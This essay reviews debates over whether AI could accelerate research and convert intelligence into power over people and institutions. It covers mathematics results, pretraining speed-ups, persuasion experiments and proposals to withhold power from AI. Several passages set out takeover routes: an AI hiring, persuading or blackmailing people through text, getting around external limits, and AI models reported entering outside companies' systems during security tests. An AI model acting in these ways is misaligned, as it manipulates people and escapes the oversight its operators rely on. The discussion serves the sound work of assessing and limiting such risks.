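Progress in mathematics has sped up dramatically. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that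 had been open since 1859. Chollet's 2017 description of mathematics as advancing at about its 1920 pace no longer fits, even if it was accurate then.

In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open math problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. These results needed very little besides thought. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that the computing for a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000, which is less than any laboratory would need to test a new drug.

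For laboratory science, Jones's example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. It made one important step of drug design enormously more productive, but he thinks this alone did not speed up drug design as a whole very much. Developers still have to find a compound that is potent enough and has few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. The same conclusion would follow from Kelly's argument.

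The contrast with mathematics is suggestive, but the AlphaFold example is a judgment about a single tool. Jones also uses it to argue that bottlenecks are strong, so it is not an independent test of his model. A computer can also often check a mathematical proof, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics and to discard the AI's mistakes. The 2026 results therefore can't show how much AI benefits from not needing experiments and how much it benefits from having answers that are easy to check. A field like philosophy, which needs few experiments but has no reliable way to check answers, would be a better test.

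Proving a theorem is only one of the tasks in turning mathematics into new technology, and the later ones may be slow. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, said that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's 372 results. He had no doubt that some would have practical value if the relevant mathematicians came to understand the new ideas, or if people handed that job to AI as well.

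### AI research

AI research, the field that matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion, falls somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science. Much of it is programming, but researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes time and expensive computers.

There are signs of a bottleneck here too. In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared several estimates of the gains from AI. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in the amount of code its staff added to their projects with its Mythos Preview model, but self-reported productivity gains were only about twofold to fourfold. Writing code is only one of many tasks, and producing more of it does not always improve its quality. METR noted that the reports behind the productivity figures contained strong warnings to interpret them cautiously.

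The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its prediction errors as "loss". OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

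Progress that is seven times faster on this measure doesn't mean that AI capability is growing seven times faster. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to do things like solve scientific problems and write programs. Broader measures of capability don't show the same break in the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

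The cause of the faster fall is also uncertain. AI may have helped OpenAI's researchers find better methods, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, it then solved the problem, applied two years of human research all at once, and used computing power it couldn't use well before. That would produce a sharp drop in loss even if AI had contributed nothing.

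Anthropic's recent speed-up has a similar rival explanation. Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, discussed it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit AI coding assistants for Anthropic's speed-up, but nobody credited them for OpenAI's, when such assistants were much weaker. Both companies may have sped up when they began large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links faster progress on three of four measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

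Evidence from inside AI companies could help settle this, but little of it is public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and even they could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

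Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. This suggests that progress doesn't come only from buying more computers, and that more intelligent researchers might speed it up by finding better algorithms faster. But he also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so even a company with a million brilliant AI researchers could be held back by a shortage of computing power.

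## Can intelligence be turned into power over people and institutions?

Even a machine that made discoveries very quickly would need people to act on them, or a way to do without people. Cegłowski doubted that intelligence would be enough for either, and supported his argument with examples involving cats and emus.

### Cats and emus

In a 2016 talk posted on his website, Idle Words, Cegłowski asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move, would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could spend his whole career studying cats, but he still couldn't make an unwilling one get in. An AI on a server would have no body, so it would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. Cegłowski added that a huge gap in intelligence might not help, since a superintelligence might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats.

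Cegłowski then imagines Einstein, whom he jokingly describes as burly, trying to control the cat. Einstein could use force, but his genius wouldn't help him with that, and the cat might do quite well in the fight. Cegłowski extends the argument to organized groups with weapons, using emus as his example. In his telling, Australian troops with machine guns on fast trucks set out to massacre emus in the 1930s, but the birds scattered and won.

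The real campaign was much smaller. In November 1932, the Australian government sent Major G. P. W. Meredith, two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition to a wheat-growing district of Western Australia, where about 20,000 emus were damaging crops. The soldiers tried mounting a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't catch the birds and the ride was too rough to aim. Meredith claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds. That was about 5 percent of the emus, so the operation did fail. But the authorities also paid bounties, which gave many people a reason to shoot emus, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934.

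MIRI replied in 2017 that repeated encounters favor the side that is more intelligent and adaptive. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emu bounties fit this pattern, but they worked by paying many people to do something simple, which takes money and organization more than brilliance. Emus also couldn't study the machine guns used against them, while people would learn during a long contest with an AI. The outcome would depend on who learned faster and on whether people could still try again after a first defeat.

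MIRI replied to the Hawking's cat argument that an AI needs only an internet connection to get things done in a modern economy. Software can trade stocks, rent computers, make phone calls and hire freelancers, so an AI could pay someone to do a physical task, much as Hawking could have asked an assistant to handle his cat. In response to the Einstein's cat argument, MIRI pointed out that people are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. A machine could persuade, hire or blackmail them using only text.

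The cat comparison fails for a machine that can communicate with people and pay them. It still works in one respect, because hired people can refuse, quit or call the police, and a bank can freeze an account. Power gained this way would depend on their continued cooperation.

Cegłowski's own talk suggests that clever people can be dangerous to listen to. He called himself "an incredibly persuadable person" and said that many believers in superintelligence are smart enough to out-argue anyone. He ended by telling his audience to learn from Hawking's cat and not let the geniuses of their industry talk them into anything. People need this sensible advice only because they, unlike cats, can be persuaded by argument.

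Cegłowski doesn't seem to have written a sequel. His best-known essays since 2016 are about spaceflight. He has more recently described AI as transformative, which is consistent with what he said in 2016 and doesn't suggest that he has changed his mind about runaway machines.

### How persuasive is AI?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because human persuaders are already close to the limit. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress. He argued that someone who had met only the people of their own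 village could not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, so there is no reason to put the limit at the best persuader seen so far.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI with human persuaders. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, the best individual human moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, compared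 with an average of 13.9 for AI.

AI seems to have won mostly because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to short messages at human speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. So these results don't suggest that the AI had found arguments too clever for a human to think of. But nobody would slow the AI down outside an experiment, so it would keep the advantage of making far more arguments per minute.

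In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests because people often give to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to give a few pence to a good cause is weak evidence about whether AI could talk them into something dangerous, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction remains largely untested.

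Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months.

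Political campaigns may care about small effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But people can scroll past a chatbot as easily as an advertisement, and few will spend 14 minutes arguing with one about policy without being paid.

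To manipulate people, an AI would probably also have to hide its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive by at least 2 points on each of 60 British policy issues.

These studies suggest that it is hard to control a whole population's beliefs for years. They are less reassuring about a machine that needs one person to make one decision, such as approving a payment or granting access to a computer system. It wouldn't matter then if the person changed their mind a month later.

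### Withholding power from AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the debate should focus on power rather than intelligence, which they consider too poorly defined to compare species on a single scale. Modern humans can change the planet's climate, even though they differ little biologically from their distant ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that humans are powerful because of their technology rather than their intelligence.

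Like Henrich's account of cumulative culture, this argument shows that power can grow enormously while brains stay the same, but it doesn't show what would happen if brains improved too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, asks how people developed that technology if not through intelligence. Its author accepts that the most powerful people aren't usually the most intelligent, but adds that they can hire physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power, and a machine could supply large amounts of it to whoever has the money and the goals, or use it for goals of its own.

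Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The 2026 reply objects that this is true by definition, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. Chess players used to argue that a human and a computer working together could beat the best computer alone, but according to the reply, the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, but they attribute it to human slowness, which they think is irrelevant to most real tasks. The persuasion experiments suggest that speed matters for more tasks than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

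Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which AI becomes more capable, gains power, and then escapes human control. They propose stopping AI from gaining the power, and this proposal doesn't depend on winning the argument about definitions. People who fear superintelligence tend to concentrate on giving AI good goals instead, because they assume that a capable enough AI will get power whatever anyone does. To limit an AI system's power, organizations can give it access only to what it needs for its task, audit its work, and install automatic shutoffs like the ones that halt trading when a stock market crashes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI are, and should be, outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

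The point that power takes more than intelligence is a good answer to anyone who assumes self-improvement leads directly to world domination. A program that rewrites its own code doesn't acquire a bank account or a factory by doing so. But external limits work only if people maintain them and the AI can't get around them. Anthropic, Meta and Google have confirmed that their AI models entered outside companies' computer systems during security tests in 2026. That is far from running a company, but it is an example of AI obtaining access that nobody meant to give it.

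Alexander compares Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards to ordinary computer security, which works against ordinary criminals but isn't enough against a foreign intelligence service. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, and it still has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies. Alexander thinks such safeguards are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people more time, but he doesn't expect them to hold against something much more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to become much more capable than people assisted by AI, so much of the disagreement about safeguards is about how capable AI will become.

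### Will people hand power over anyway?

An AI wouldn't need to seize power if people gave it power voluntarily, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to do so slowly. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, including whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A well-known tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

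Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. He wrote in 2025 that no hospital has a good AI sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, usually without a formal decision by their institutions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures show that people adopt AI quickly, though a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can still ignore the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

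Competition could lead companies that use AI for advice to let it make decisions. If a company that lets AI decide moves faster than one that checks every decision, the careful company may lose customers until it stops checking. *AI is Not Normal Technology* applies this reasoning to AI developers. Many of their employees believe that building a safe superintelligence first is the best protection against a dangerous one, so even the people most worried about safety have a reason to hurry.

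Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main counterexample. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the opposite happened in social media. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. A car crash is much easier to attribute. Competition therefore seems most likely to erode human control where AI's mistakes are hard to notice or trace, as they would be if AI advised a government on economic policy.

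Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified and it involves different dynamics. Alexander considers this a serious omission because he thinks military competition drives arms races. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Regulators can revoke the licenses of companies that cut corners, but they have no comparable authority over rival armies. The case for withholding power from AI is therefore least developed for the military, where AI could gain the most power.

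### Bureaucracies

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think that some AI enthusiasts misunderstand what officials do. These enthusiasts hope to replace officials who distort or ignore their leaders' orders with software that simply obeys. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which let millions of people coordinate by summarizing a complicated world. Prices and census categories are such summaries, and each leaves something out. AI's summaries also leave things out, especially rare or new situations, because developers train models to do well on average.

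Governments also have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. The Work Projects Administration, an American job-creation agency of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against immediately helping the unemployed. More intelligence might clarify the consequences of each choice, but it couldn't establish how much each goal should count. Officials can also have reasons to mislead their superiors. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials manipulated the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if the leaders switched to reports written by AI, officials would slant the documents the AI reads.

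This argument is strong against rulers who expect AI to make a country run itself, but weaker against a machine with its own goals, which wouldn't have to balance everyone else's goals fairly. An institution with bad information can also still do harm. In one of Farrell and Shalizi's own examples, Chinese provinces under Mao exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took crops based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

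Institutions can also limit AI just by being slow, as in software security. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders, who can use it to find and fix flaws in their own programs before attackers find them. Google, for instance, has used language models to help find flaws in open-source software. But once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it.

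If AI speeds up only the finding of flaws, repairs will be the bottleneck, as Jones's model would predict. The critics would then be right that human institutions limit what intelligence can accomplish, but those institutions would be limiting defense. An attacker would need only one unfixed flaw and wouldn't have to wait for anyone's approval to use it.
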